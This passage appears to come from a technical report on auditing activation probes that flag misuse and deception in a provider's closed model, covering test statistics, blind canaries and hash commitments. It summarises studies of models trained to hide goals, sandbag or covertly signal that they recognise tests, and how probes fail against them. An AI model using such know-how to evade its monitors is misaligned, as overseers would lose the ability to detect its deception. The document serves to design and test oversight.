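The deployer already knows what its own users wrote, so activations would mainly reveal the system prompt and the reasoning, which the provider hides. An auditor who receives activations from live traffic may learn what users wrote, and should protect the activations as carefully as the conversations.

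Vectors from one middle layer don't directly reveal the weights, because many nonlinear steps separate them from the text. They do help a competitor train an imitation, since each vector carries thousands of numbers. Vectors from the final layer can reveal some weights exactly if the provider also shares the model's raw scores. The last step of a typical language model multiplies the final activation vector by a matrix of weights to get a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. If the vectors have 4,000 entries, 4,000 linearly independent vectors and their raw scores determine that matrix completely.

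Probe scores leak information in the same way, but more slowly. An unrounded score from a known linear probe gives one equation about the activation vector, w·h + b = z, where z is the score before the sigmoid. If the vector has 4,000 entries, a deployer that could install 4,000 different probes and run them on the same token could solve for the whole vector. Someone with 4,001 suitable activation vectors and their scores could also solve for a secret probe's weights and bias. A provider can limit both leaks by rounding scores and restricting how many probes a customer may install.

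### The acceptance test

Before relying on a probe, the deployer should test it on labelled examples that the provider has never seen. The provider first fixes the specification, including the threshold. Somebody else collects texts that resemble the deployer's traffic, labels them and keeps them sealed until the test. The deployer and the provider agree on pass marks before anyone sees a score.

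Suppose the set contains 200 positives, which the probe should flag, and 2,000 negatives, which it should not. The probe flags 180 positives and 20 negatives, so it has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n examples is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives margins of about ±4 percentage points for detection and ±0.4 points for false alarms, so the true detection rate is probably between 86% and 94%, and the true false-alarm rate between about 0.6% and 1.4%. On 100,000 harmless requests a day, that range is about 600 to 1,400 false alarms. Halving a margin takes four times as many examples, and a margin of ±0.1 points on a 1% rate takes about 38,000 negatives. Tillman and Mossing's test set for harassment had 149 positives and 373 negatives. That suited their purpose of comparing methods, but with 373 negatives,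 a 1% false-alarm rate has a margin of about ±1 point.

These margins assume independent examples, and ten rewordings of one scenario are worth little more than one. Setting the threshold takes a separate supply of negatives. Gao gives the minimum number m needed for 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is no higher than a target α:

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

The minimum is 59 negatives for a 5% target and 299 for a 1% target. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23 independent negatives for this purpose, too few even for a 10% target, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

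Wrong labels can distort the result more than chance does. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the labels in a public dataset of answers that models gave under pressure. The checking model's labels differed from the dataset's on 34% of the samples marked as lies. If that 34% were all honest, a perfect probe would appear to catch only 66% of the lies. And if 1% of the negatives are really positives, a perfect probe would appear to have a 1% false-alarm rate.

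With a closed model, the test texts must pass through the provider's machines, so the deployer can use each set only once and should hold back several sets for later. A test through the ordinary interface measures how accurate the reported scores are but not how the provider produced them, because a good text classifier might also pass. An auditor with supervised access can confirm that the scores came from the agreed probe.

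### How accurate current probes are

Researchers usually summarise a probe's accuracy as its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe can have a high value and still miss most positives at a false-alarm rate the deployer can accept. In an extreme case from *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. The probe was applied to the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed runs by Google's Gemini.

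| What the probe looks for | Source | AUROC | Detection | False-alarm target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification by an agent | *AgentDecept* | 0.979 | 18.9% | 1% |
| Harmful prompts | Shire and Kim | 0.917 | 39.6% | 1% |
| High-stakes requests (activations and text combined) | Gao | 0.957 | 64.2% | 5% |
| Agents about to obey planted instructions | Gao | 0.922 | 0 of 38 cases | 5% |

A threshold may not even meet its false-alarm target on new data. In Gao's experiment with planted instructions, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test set.

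A deception probe's accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues tested a probe like Goldowsky-Dill's on models instructed to lie and on 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Its median balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, was 0.85 for the prompted lies and 0.52 for the trained ones, where guessing gives 0.50. A newer probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" scored 0.81 on the prompted lies and 0.65 on the trained ones.

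Hollinsworth and colleagues have since done much better with more data and larger probes. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested whether they could detect agents carrying out hidden side tasks. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one benchmark, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. They also tested probes on eight models that denied having hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the eight but only 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at mathematics, which may not have believed it had such a goal. Asking the models directly and measuring how strongly they leaned towards "Yes" or "No" worked about as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues still list false alarms as a possible obstacle to deployment.

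A deployer should specify the kind of deception it wants the probe to detect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the paper's baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108.

Scores for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model recognises that it is being tested, deserve less trust. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on six datasets using Llama 3.3 70B, and the best probe from each had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.83. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) showed that such probes may mostly respond to a test's format. A probe trained in the standard way on a smaller Llama model classified 94.5% of ordinary user requests as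 evaluations after a language model had rewritten them as benchmark questions. Training on examples that separated format from purpose cut this to 7.2%.

These probes did worse in the most recent test. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a § sign in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They used the sign to label each response, and ten linear probes did not consistently beat chance at predicting these labels. They had fitted the probes to the original model before this training, so changes in the activations may explain part of the failure. Even so, a provider could report scores like these honestly and still give the deployer almost no information about whether the model had recognised an evaluation.

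### Retesting after every update

A probe is trained on the activations of one particular set of weights. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) kept probes for two open models frozen and ran 2,520 tests after changing the models in routine ways. Lowering the numerical precision reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal data degraded most and probes for refusals least.

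A model update can make a probe's threshold unreliable even if the probe still ranks texts well. If an update raises every pre-sigmoid score by the same amount, positives still rank above negatives, but many harmless texts now cross the threshold. Shire and Kim tested this on 16 public model updates, two of them on a second dataset as well. In 11 of the 18 tests, the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. Nine of the 11 tests started from a base model not yet trained to follow instructions, and a provider would rarely make such an update to a live service. But between two releases of Mistral's chat model, the probe's detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

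Changing a model's numerical precision looks safer than fine-tuning it, but the probe still needs retesting. Duan's criteria measured ranking, not the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning did much more harm than lower precision, but standard probes on one small model got noticeably worse in a 4-bit format.

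The repair that takes the least work is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold so that it again flags 1% of them. This restored the false-alarm rate in all nine tests where Shire and Kim tried it. The deployer or an auditor should supply those prompts, because whoever controls them can disable the probe. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 harmless prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold let through more than 98% of harmful prompts. Another repair maps the new model's activations back to the old model's activation space. It restored the ranking in every case where Duan judged a repair necessary, but in Shire and Kim's tests it often left the false-alarm rate far from its target.

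Resetting the threshold needs no new labels, but the deployer needs a fresh sealed batch of labelled positives to measure how many harmful texts the probe still catches. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that a developer can also train a model so that a fixed probe's score falls while the unwanted behaviour continues. The specification should therefore require the provider to announce every change to the weights, precision or hidden prompts, and to pass a new acceptance test before the deployer relies on the new scores.

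## Known-answer canary inputs

A canary is an input that the deployer mixes into its ordinary requests, already knowing what an honest score for it should look like. The deployer can send canaries through the interface it already uses, while most other checks need more access. *FlashProve-Next* points out that rerunning a request or comparing fingerprints of its activations requires the weights, the full text and the random seed, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have.

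The idea comes from outsourced computing. In *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (2001), Philippe Golle and Ilya Mironov considered projects that divide a large search among strangers' computers. The organiser secretly works out a few results in a participant's share of the search and adds them to the list of results to look for. The participant can't tell these planted results from the real targets, so anyone who skips half the work will probably fail to report some of them. Probe scores are harder to check this way because even an honest probe makes mistakes, so a wrong score on a canary doesn't prove cheating. The deployer also has to disguise its canaries, which the organiser of a search doesn't need to do because planted results already look like real targets.

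Laboratory staff know which sample is the test in a declared proficiency test, but not in a blind one. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* notes that laboratories may analyse a declared sample several times and report the average, although they analyse a real sample only once. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on blind samples than on declared ones. Those laboratories had no particular reason to cheat. If a provider does have a reason, a declared test shows only that it can produce genuine scores when it wants to.

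### Ways to know the answer

| Canary | What the deployer knows | What it can expose | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled text | Whether the text has the property | Invented scores, hidden alarms | A good text classifier used instead of the probe |
| Pair of texts | Which one should score higher, or that both should score about the same | Scores that ignore the content | Any fake that keeps the order |
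| Exact repeat | The two scores should match | Random numbers, unannounced changes | Any consistent fake |
| Text scored in a supervised session | The genuine score, within the tolerance | Most changes to the model, probe or report | Changes to other requests only |
| Text scored by an open model | A rough estimate of the score | Large errors | Small errors |

The deployer can take labelled texts from the sets it held back after the acceptance test. These work well for a misuse probe that scores the prompt, because the deployer writes the prompt. A deception probe scores a reply that the model writes. The deployer can instruct the model to lie about a checkable fact, but must read the reply to know its label. Such canaries also cover only instructed lies, and the deception probe that Cooney and colleagues tested did much better on those than on lies that came from training.

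A pair might consist of a request for an email that tricks a bank's customers into giving up their passwords and a request for an email that warns them about the trick. The two requests share most of their words, but a misuse probe should score the first higher. The deployer can also change an irrelevant detail, such as a city's name, and expect nearly equal scores. Genuine probes sometimes fail both tests, so the deployer should measure how often the genuine probe fails them during the acceptance test.

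Sending the same input again takes the least work. Only the scores for the prompt have to match, because a model usually samples its reply at random. A provider could also pass this check by storing scores and returning them for repeated texts.

The most informative canaries come from a supervised session, in which an auditor watches the provider run the agreed model and probe on chosen texts and records the scores. Suppose a text scored 0.75 and the tolerance is 0.02. If the provider later replaces the probe with a text classifier, it must report a score between 0.73 and 0.77 to pass. If the classifier's scores on such texts were spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would pass one canary 4% of the time and all of three canaries less than 0.01% of the time. Texts that the genuine probe gets wrong should be especially useful, because a different classifier is unlikely to make the same mistakes. This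 is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and a provider could train its classifier to imitate the probe.

Recorded scores stop being valid when the provider changes the weights, precision or hidden prompts. They also stop being useful if the provider keeps the texts from the session, because it can then recognise them when the auditor sends them again. The auditor could prevent this by running the session on hardware that hides the texts from the provider. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells this kind of computing, reports that code for reading a model's layers ran well enough inside its system and that the reading itself added little to the overhead.

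### When an open model can stand in for a closed one

A deployer without access to a supervised session might train its own probe on an open model and use its scores as estimates of the provider's. Chlenski and colleagues measured how well one model can stand in for another, on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They used log-odds, a closely related quantity, rather than probe scores. For a yes-or-no question, the log-odds are the model's raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no". This equals z·v, where z is the model's final activation vector and v is a fixed vector, so it is a linear probe on the last layer with no offset. An outsider can calculate it from the log-probabilities that some interfaces return.

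The main test used 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each pair of models, Chlenski and colleagues calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's log-odds that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The median was 0.718. When they paired an open model they ran themselves with a closed one, r² ranged from 0.097 to 0.845, and the smallest open model did worst. Agreement also depended on the task, with a median of only 0.224 on WinoGrande, which tests whom or what an ambiguous word refers to.

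Much of the agreement between Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on BoolQ was about which answer was right. Their r² was 0.66 over all the questions, but 0.42 for questions whose answer was "true" and 0.35 for those whose answer was "false". At 0.42, knowing the open model's value narrows the likely range of the closed model's value by only about a quarter. A deployer who already has a labelled text would therefore learn little more from an open model's score.

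Models differed even more in which parts of the input affected their answers. When Chlenski and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and compared the changes in log-odds between models, the median r² was 0.451, and it fell to 0.168 when they removed single words. An open model may therefore be a poor predictor of how much the closed model's score should change between two inputs that differ by only a word or two.

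An open model was better at predicting which sentence most influenced GPT-4o's answer when one sentence carried most of the evidence. Qwen 2.5 14B identified the most influential sentence 82% of the time on the third of prompts where a sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, and 47% of the time on the rest. Guessing would have been right 29% of the time. Choosing the prompts on which Qwen was most confident did not improve the match. To make a pair of canaries, a deployer could therefore start with a text in which one sentence clearly carries the harmful content, and remove that sentence to create the second text. The deployer should still compare the open model's estimates with the provider's scores in the acceptance test, since nobody appears to have measured this kind of agreement for deception or misuse probes.

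This uncertainty doesn't arise if the provider is serving an open model. The deployer can rent a suitable machine for a few hours, compute genuine scores for several hundred canaries and reuse them until the agreed model changes.

### The procedure

1. Build the canaries. Write down the expected result for each one and how far an honest score could stray from it, and have a second person check the labels.
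2. Disguise them, so that they match real requests in wording, length, conversation history and account.
3. Mix them into ordinary traffic at random times, and keep a private list of which requests are canaries.
4. Compare each reported score with the expected result, under a rule fixed in advance.
5. Count the wrong scores and test whether an honest provider would plausibly produce that many.

US government guidelines for workplace drug testing (Federal Register, 2023) similarly require each federal agency to send its laboratory at least 3% blind samples, up to 400 a year. About 75% of these contain no drugs, 15% contain one or more, and 10% are adulterated samples or substitutes for urine. The collector fills in the same form as for a real sample, invents initials for the label and tries to spread the blind samples randomly among the real ones. The medical review officer, who interprets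 the results, receives a copy of the form that identifies the sample as blind. A deployer's reviewers need a similar notice so that they don't treat a canary's alarm as one caused by a real user.

### The chance of missing a cheat

Let f be the share of scores that the provider falsifies, d the chance that a falsified score on a canary looks wrong, and m the number of canaries. If the provider can't recognise canaries, it falsifies each one with probability f, so each canary exposes it with probability f·d. If the canaries are independent, the chance that none of them exposes the provider is

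P(miss) = (1 − f·d)^m

With f = 5%, d = 0.9 and m = 100, this is 0.955^100, or about 1%.

Now suppose that the provider recognises a share r of the canaries and reports genuine scores for them. Only the remaining canaries can expose it, so the formula becomes

P(miss) = (1 − (1 − r)·f·d)^m

With r = 80%, the chance of missing the same cheat rises to about 40%. The deployer would need about 510 canaries instead of 100 to bring it back to 1%.

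A provider can also choose f based on how it is tested. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* analyses this problem for projects that run on volunteers' computers. The organiser checks random results, and if it catches a saboteur, it discards all of that person's results and bans them. A saboteur who always cheats is soon caught, so a saboteur does the most damage by cheating at some lower rate.

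The same reasoning applies to a provider that would lose the contract if caught. To get away with as many false scores as possible, it would maximise f·(1 − f·d)^m by setting f = 1/(d·(m + 1)). With 100 canaries and d = 0.9, it would falsify about 1.1% of scores and have a 37% chance of escaping detection. Doubling the number of canaries roughly halves that percentage of false scores but barely changes the chance of escape. Canaries can therefore limit how much a provider falsifies, but they can't rule out a small amount. After a confirmed failure, the deployer should adapt Sarmenta's rule about discarding earlier results by reviewing the requests scored since the provider last passed a test.

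### Why negative canaries can't reveal hidden alarms

In the formula, f is the share of falsified scores among requests that resemble the canaries, which may differ greatly from the share in all traffic. For example, a provider that hides alarms changes only scores above the threshold. It leaves the scores of harmless canaries unchanged because they fall below the threshold, so d is zero and the chance of missing the cheating is 100% for any m.

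In the earlier example, a provider hides 50 of the 550 alarms in 10,000 requests, which falsifies 0.5% of all scores but 9.1% of the alarms. If the provider picked those alarms at random, a deployer who sent 100 positive canaries with d = 0.9 would miss the cheat only 0.02% of the time. If the deployer instead sent 100 canaries with the same share of positives as its traffic, only five or six would be positive, and the deployer would miss the cheat 60% to 65% of the time.

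However, the provider in that example hid the alarms that would look worst in court, rather than picking at random. If the canaries are routine requests for malware and the provider hides only cases that involve children or large customers, f is zero for the canaries. The deployer therefore has to work out which alarms the provider would most want to hide, and make some canaries resemble them.

Negative canaries can expose a provider that protects itself by flagging too much, and they show whether the false-alarm rate has drifted. Drug-testing laboratories are checked with mostly negative samples because a false positive could get an innocent employee fired. But a deployer that is mainly worried about the provider hiding alarms should send a larger share of positives.

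### Allowing for an honest probe's errors

Suppose that the acceptance test showed a detection rate of 90%. An honest provider will then miss about 10 of 100 positive canaries, with some variation from chance. The number of misses X follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(100, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(100 − k)

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k canaries out of 100. Adding up these probabilities shows that an honest provider has about a 1% chance of 18 or more misses, so the deployer could set the limit there. A provider that hides a share f of its alarms has a miss rate of 0.1 + 0.9f, which gives these results:

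| Alarms hidden | Expected misses in 100 | Chance of failing the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1% |
| 5% | 14.5 | 19% |
| 10% | 19 | 64% |
| 20% | 28 | 99% |

At f = 5%, the deployer now misses a cheating provider 81% of the time, compared with 1% under the simple formula. The deployer would need about 1,100 positive canaries to catch 99% of such providers while still accusing only 1% of honest ones.

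Texts that the genuine probe is known to flag by a wide margin avoid most of this problem. An honest provider should almost never miss them, so a single miss is strong evidence, and a provider that hides 5% of its alarms would pass a test of 100 such texts only about 0.6% of the time. The drug-testing guidelines use the same approach, with positive blind samples at 1.5 to 2 times the concentration that triggers a positive result. But a provider that lowers every score slightly would still pass, because only borderline texts would fall below the threshold. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* makes the related point that tests of forensic examiners can't separate the best performers from the worst unless the items vary in difficulty. A deployer should add some borderline texts with recorded scores, and compare the scores as well as the alarms.

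The 90% detection rate is also only an estimate. In the acceptance test described earlier, the true rate could have been as low as 86%. An honest provider with that rate would fail the test about 16% of the time, so basing the limit on the low end of the range is safer. Even if an honest provider has only a 1% chance of failing each test, monthly testing gives it about an 11% chance of failing at least once in a year.

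A deployer should investigate a failed test before accusing the provider. Under the drug-testing guidelines, the medical review officer asks the laboratory, the supplier of the blind sample and the collector whether they made a mistake, and the government investigates if nobody can explain the result. Hundl and colleagues, who describe blind testing at the Houston Forensic Science Center, traced every unexpected result to how the staff had prepared the sample. In one case, the staff had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both. The equivalent mistake for a deployer would be giving a canary input the wrong label.

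### Keeping canaries hard to recognise

The Houston programme also shows that people sometimes recognise planted samples. Between 2015 and 2018 the analysts identified 51 of 861 completed blind cases, or about 6%, not counting 40 others in which they knew they were taking part in a blind check. The rate was about 11% for seized drugs and 3% for blood and urine tests. Analysts who spotted a blind case received a Starbucks gift card, and a wrong guess cost them $1.

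Small details revealed that the cases were tests. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, and several kits had consecutive case numbers. Two analysts who worked near each other received parts of the same drug sample and noticed that their measurements were almost identical. An examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection.

A provider can recognize canaries by similar signs. Carefully written prompts may give the test away, as the neat handwriting did, and so may a burst of prompts from a new account, as the consecutive case numbers did. Prompts from a public benchmark would also stand out, as would two halves of a pair sent within a minute of each other. The Houston staff made their samples more realistic by using drugs and guns that the police had planned to destroy. The closest equivalent for a deployer is to start from real requests, remove personal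 details and change only what is needed to give the text a known label. The deployer should keep typing errors and earlier messages, and send the two halves of a pair on different days from different accounts.

The deployer can estimate the recognition rate, r, before sending any canaries by training a classifier, or asking a language model, to tell a sample of them from ordinary requests. It can then revise the canaries until the success rate is close to chance. This estimate is a lower bound on r, because the provider also sees timing, account histories and other customers' traffic. Six per cent is probably also too low, because an analyst competing for a gift card has far less data to compare than a provider with automated tools.

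A provider that wants to falsify only a few scores is especially hard to catch, because it doesn't need to identify every canary. To hide 50 alarms in 10,000 requests, it can falsify scores only for requests it is confident are real, such as those from accounts with months of varied activity, and report genuine scores for the rest. The deployer should therefore send some canaries from its oldest and busiest accounts.

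### Reuse and rate limits

A canary is safest when the deployer uses it only once, because the provider can store the text and may recognise it later. If the deployer complains about a particular score, the provider learns that the request was a canary and can look for others like it. It's better to report an overall failure rate first, and reveal individual canaries only when necessary for an investigation.

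Sending the same text repeatedly over time helps detect drift, because its genuine score should stay the same between announced updates. The provider is least likely to notice the repeats where real users also send identical text, as in automated reports or standard forms.

Positive canaries also raise the number of alarms, which the provider can see. On traffic with 550 alarms a day, the normal daily variation is about plus or minus 23. Ten extra alarms a day would not stand out, but 100 would, so a batch of 100 positive canaries should be spread over about ten days. If the property is so rare that the probe raises only ten alarms a day, the same schedule would double the daily alarms. The deployer then has to spread the test over months or accept a higher recognition rate.

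A provider might also restrict an account that sends too many requests, or suspend one that asks for help with weapons. The contract should therefore let the deployer send up to an agreed number of unannounced canaries without penalty. The provider would then know that some requests are canaries, but not which ones. The deployer has to keep canaries away from tools that could do real damage, because an agent might carry out the request.

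### Providers that switch models

A provider can use parallel serving, answering users with one model and checks with another. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which tests the identity of models used as coding agents, assumes that the provider knows the public test suite and how the verifier scores it. It also assumes that the provider may change its instructions or messages in response. The paper's verdicts are evidence about behaviour, not proof of which weights the provider ran.

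*Trust from afar*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, measured how many queries it takes to tell a trusted copy of GPT-2 from fine-tuned, compressed, switching and backdoored versions. The choice of queries mattered more than how the model had been modified. A system that switched between models could pass tests made of repeated tokens, but a single test that mixed different kinds of input exposed it. A backdoored model, which misbehaves only when it sees a trigger, passed every ordinary kind of test, but one query designed around the trigger was enough to detect it.

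This is only an analogy for probe scores, but it suggests that a deployer is better off with several kinds of canary than with more of one kind. Recorded scores, labelled texts and pairs fail in different ways, as do canaries in different languages, lengths and formats.

Variety only helps if the provider can't tell which requests are canaries. When r = 1 in the miss formula, the chance of missing the cheat is 100% however many canaries the deployer sends. *Trust from afar* likewise concludes that no statistical test can by itself rule out that a provider is switching models during an audit, so it proposes adding a zero-knowledge proof that ties each response to a model the provider has committed to in advance.

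## Making the provider commit before it knows what will be checked

Canaries stop working once the provider can recognise them. One remedy is to make the provider record its internal results for every request and commit to that record before it learns which parts will be inspected. The provider then has to decide whether to cheat on a request without knowing whether that request will be checked.

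### Why asking for activations isn't enough

An earlier approach makes the provider send evidence from inside the model along with the text. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2024, describes such a protocol for people who rent computing power from small companies to run large open models. The provider uses a small network to compress the last layer's activations for the prompt into a vector of about 4 kilobytes, and returns the vector with the reply. The user feeds the vector to a second network and compares its prediction with the correct answer, which the user works out from the prompt. The platform that connects users and providers trains these networks so that the prediction is correct only if the activations came from the named model.

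In the simplest version, the provider can also work out the right prediction. Sun and colleagues found that it could then search for a vector that passed the check without running any language model, and the search succeeded 99.9% of the time. They therefore made the right prediction depend on a secret that only the user and the platform know. In tests on five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, the improved check wrongly rejected the named model on 3.0% to 4.4% of prompts and accepted a smaller substitute on less than 3%. The platform has to keep changing the secret, because with Llama 2 13B, a provider that collected more than about 400 prompts under one secret could train an adapter that made a small model's activations pass at least half the time.

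Liu argues that this protocol leaves room for parallel serving. In Liu's description, the user asks for the vector after the provider has answered, so the provider can send ordinary requests to a substitute and each check to the advertised model. In the published protocol, the vector comes with every reply, which makes parallel serving harder. But the vector covers only the prompt, so a provider could run the prompt through the advertised model once to get the vector and then let a smaller model write the reply. A deception probe scores the reply, so the vector would provide no evidence about the activations the probe uses.

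### Committing with a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree lets a provider commit to a long list with one short value and later reveal single entries from it. For a model's reply, the procedure would be:

1. The provider answers the request and keeps the data for each token, such as its activations and probe score.
2. It hashes each token's data together with the token's position and details of the request. These hashes are the leaves of the tree.
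3. It hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash is left. This is the root.
4. It signs the root and sends it with the answer.
5. The deployer picks some positions at random and tells the provider which ones.
6. The provider opens those positions, which means that it sends their data and the neighbouring hashes needed to rebuild the root.
7. The deployer rebuilds the root and compares it with the one it received in step 4.

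A real hash is too long to work out by hand, but a toy function shows how the tree works. We use the three token scores from the first worked example, 0.33, 0.92 and 0.40, and add a fourth of 0.58. To hash a leaf, we add 10 times its position to 3 times its score in hundredths. To hash a pair, we add 5 times the left value to 2 times the right value. In both cases, we keep only the remainder after dividing by 97.

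| Part of the tree | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 (score 0.33) | 10 + 99 = 109 | 12 |
| Leaf 2 (score 0.92) | 20 + 276 = 296 | 5 |
| Leaf 3 (score 0.40) | 30 + 120 = 150 | 53 |
| Leaf 4 (score 0.58) | 40 + 174 = 214 | 20 |
| Leaves 1 and 2 | 60 + 10 = 70 | 70 |
| Leaves 3 and 4 | 265 + 40 = 305 | 14 |
| Root | 350 + 28 = 378 | 87 |

The provider sends the root hash, 87, with its answer. If the deployer asks to see token 2, the provider sends the score, 0.92, and two hashes: 12 for the neighbouring leaf and 14 for the other half of the tree. The deployer calculates 5 for the leaf, then 70 for the pair, then 87 for the root, which matches. If the provider tries to hide the high score by claiming it was 0.60, the leaf becomes 6, the pair 72 and the root 0. This doesn't match 87, so the deployer can see that the score has changed.

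With the toy function, the provider could still avoid detection by sending 31 instead of 12 for the neighbouring leaf, which brings the root back to 87. A real hash function such as SHA-256 prevents this.

The proofs stay short as the text gets longer. A reply of 500 tokens needs nine neighbouring hashes per opened position, or 288 bytes. Each leaf needs its own random number, because a score with two decimal places has only 101 possible values and could otherwise be guessed by trying each one. The deployer should choose the positions. If a public formula derived them from the root, the provider could keep changing an unimportant detail of the data until the formula produced positions that wouldn't expose false scores.

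A deployer that receives every token's score in a signed message doesn't need a tree, because it already holds scores that the provider can't take back. The tree is useful for data that is too bulky or too sensitive to send, above all the activations. A vector of 4,000 two-byte entries takes 8 kilobytes, so one layer's activations for a 500-token reply take about 4 megabytes, while the tree's root takes 32 bytes. The provider has to store the exact activations until the deadline for checks, because recomputing them later could change the last digits and therefore the hashes. At 10,000 such replies a day, the provider would have to store about 40 gigabytes of new data each day.

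### Committing to sparse autoencoder features

Liu tested a scheme of this type in April 2026. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which lists the few features that are active in each activation vector. For each token, the provider keeps the 32 strongest features and their values and hashes them into a leaf. The leaf also includes hashes of the prompt and the reply, so the provider can't later attach the record to a different conversation.

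The verifier, who could be the deployer or an auditor, compares the opened features with reference values. Liu recorded these by running the advertised model on 96 fixed prompts, which covered tasks such as arithmetic and factual recall. Each reference lists 32 features with their usual value μ and their usual variation σ between honest runs. The verifier calculates |f − μ|/σ for each feature, where f is the opened value, and averages the results. If a feature is usually 5.0 with a variation of 0.2, an opened value of 5.1 adds 0.5 to the sum, but a missing feature counts as zero and adds 25. The verifier rejects the provider if the average is above the highest value from a set of honest runs, which was 1.51 for Qwen3 1.7B and 1.09 for two Gemma 2 models.

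All 17 cheating strategies in the main comparison scored above the limit. The table gives the most informative results.

| Advertised model | What the provider did instead | Score | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Ran another model and converted its activations | 52.4 to 81.3 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Fine-tuned a smaller Qwen3 to imitate the activations | 4.19 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Invented the best possible features without running a model | 44.2 | 1.51 |
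| Gemma 2 9B | Ran Qwen2.5 7B and converted its activations | 283.3 | 1.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to imitate the activations | 43.7 | 1.09 |

The fine-tuned Qwen3 came closest to passing. Fine-tuning also made it worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 21.2 to 32.8. But this attack used at most about 32 cents of computing, and a provider with real money to save would try much harder. Liu did not test a provider that retrains a whole model to match the published references, or any advertised model above 9 billion parameters.

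Committing added at most 2.1% to the running time for batches of 32 requests, but 18.5% for single requests. The provider sent 224 bytes per request. Honest providers should rarely fail the check. If the 112 honest runs on Qwen3 were independent, the limit of 1.51 would wrongly reject at most 2.6% of honest runs, with 95% confidence. However, results from the same session were strongly correlated, so the true rate could be higher.

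### How a provider could still pass

The scheme makes parallel serving take more compute but doesn't prevent it. A provider can write the reply with a model that needs less compute, run the advertised model over the finished text, and commit to the features from that second run, which pass because they are genuine. In Liu's test on a single graphics card with 96-token replies, cheating this way took 97% as long as honest service, which leaves a provider little reason to do it.

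The saving could be much larger for big models. A model writes one token at a time but can read a whole text in a single pass, which usually takes far less time. A provider that advertises a 70-billion-parameter model could therefore write replies with a 7-billion-parameter model and use the large one only to read them. Liu notes that the 97% figure comes from one setup and leaves out parallel hardware and shared caches. The large model's deception score would also be misleading, because that model didn't write the reply.

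Liu ran 11 of the cheating strategies against a check modelled on the older protocol of Sun and colleagues. That check accepted all 11, while the new scheme rejected them all. In the older check, the simulated provider could use the advertised model whenever it was tested, but in the new scheme it committed to features from the substitute. If it had also run the advertised model under the new scheme, it would have passed both, but it would have had to run that model for every request instead of only when tested.

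It is also unclear how the scheme would work on ordinary traffic. The best invented list of 32 features scored 44.2 because no single list can match all 96 references at once. An honest provider's list cannot match them all either, yet the honest runs scored below 1.51. The most likely explanation is that the honest runs used the reference prompts as input, and each was compared only with its own reference. If so, the test works only on requests that contain a reference prompt. Because these prompts are public, a provider could recognise them and run the advertised model only on those. Liu suggests keeping the prompts secret and changing them regularly, which would help.

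### What a closed model would need

Anyone can calculate Liu's reference values, because the models and their SAEs are public. For a closed model, the deployer would need an auditor to record them in a supervised session, using prompts that the provider can't keep. If the provider calculated its own references, it could use the substitute, which would then pass every later check because it would be compared with itself.

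The session would have to cover every numerical precision and type of hardware that the provider uses. Liu's first references for Gemma 2 2B came from only eight configurations. Some features barely varied between them, so their estimated variation was close to zero, and tiny rounding differences gave some honest runs a score of about 58. Using 32 configurations fixed the problem.

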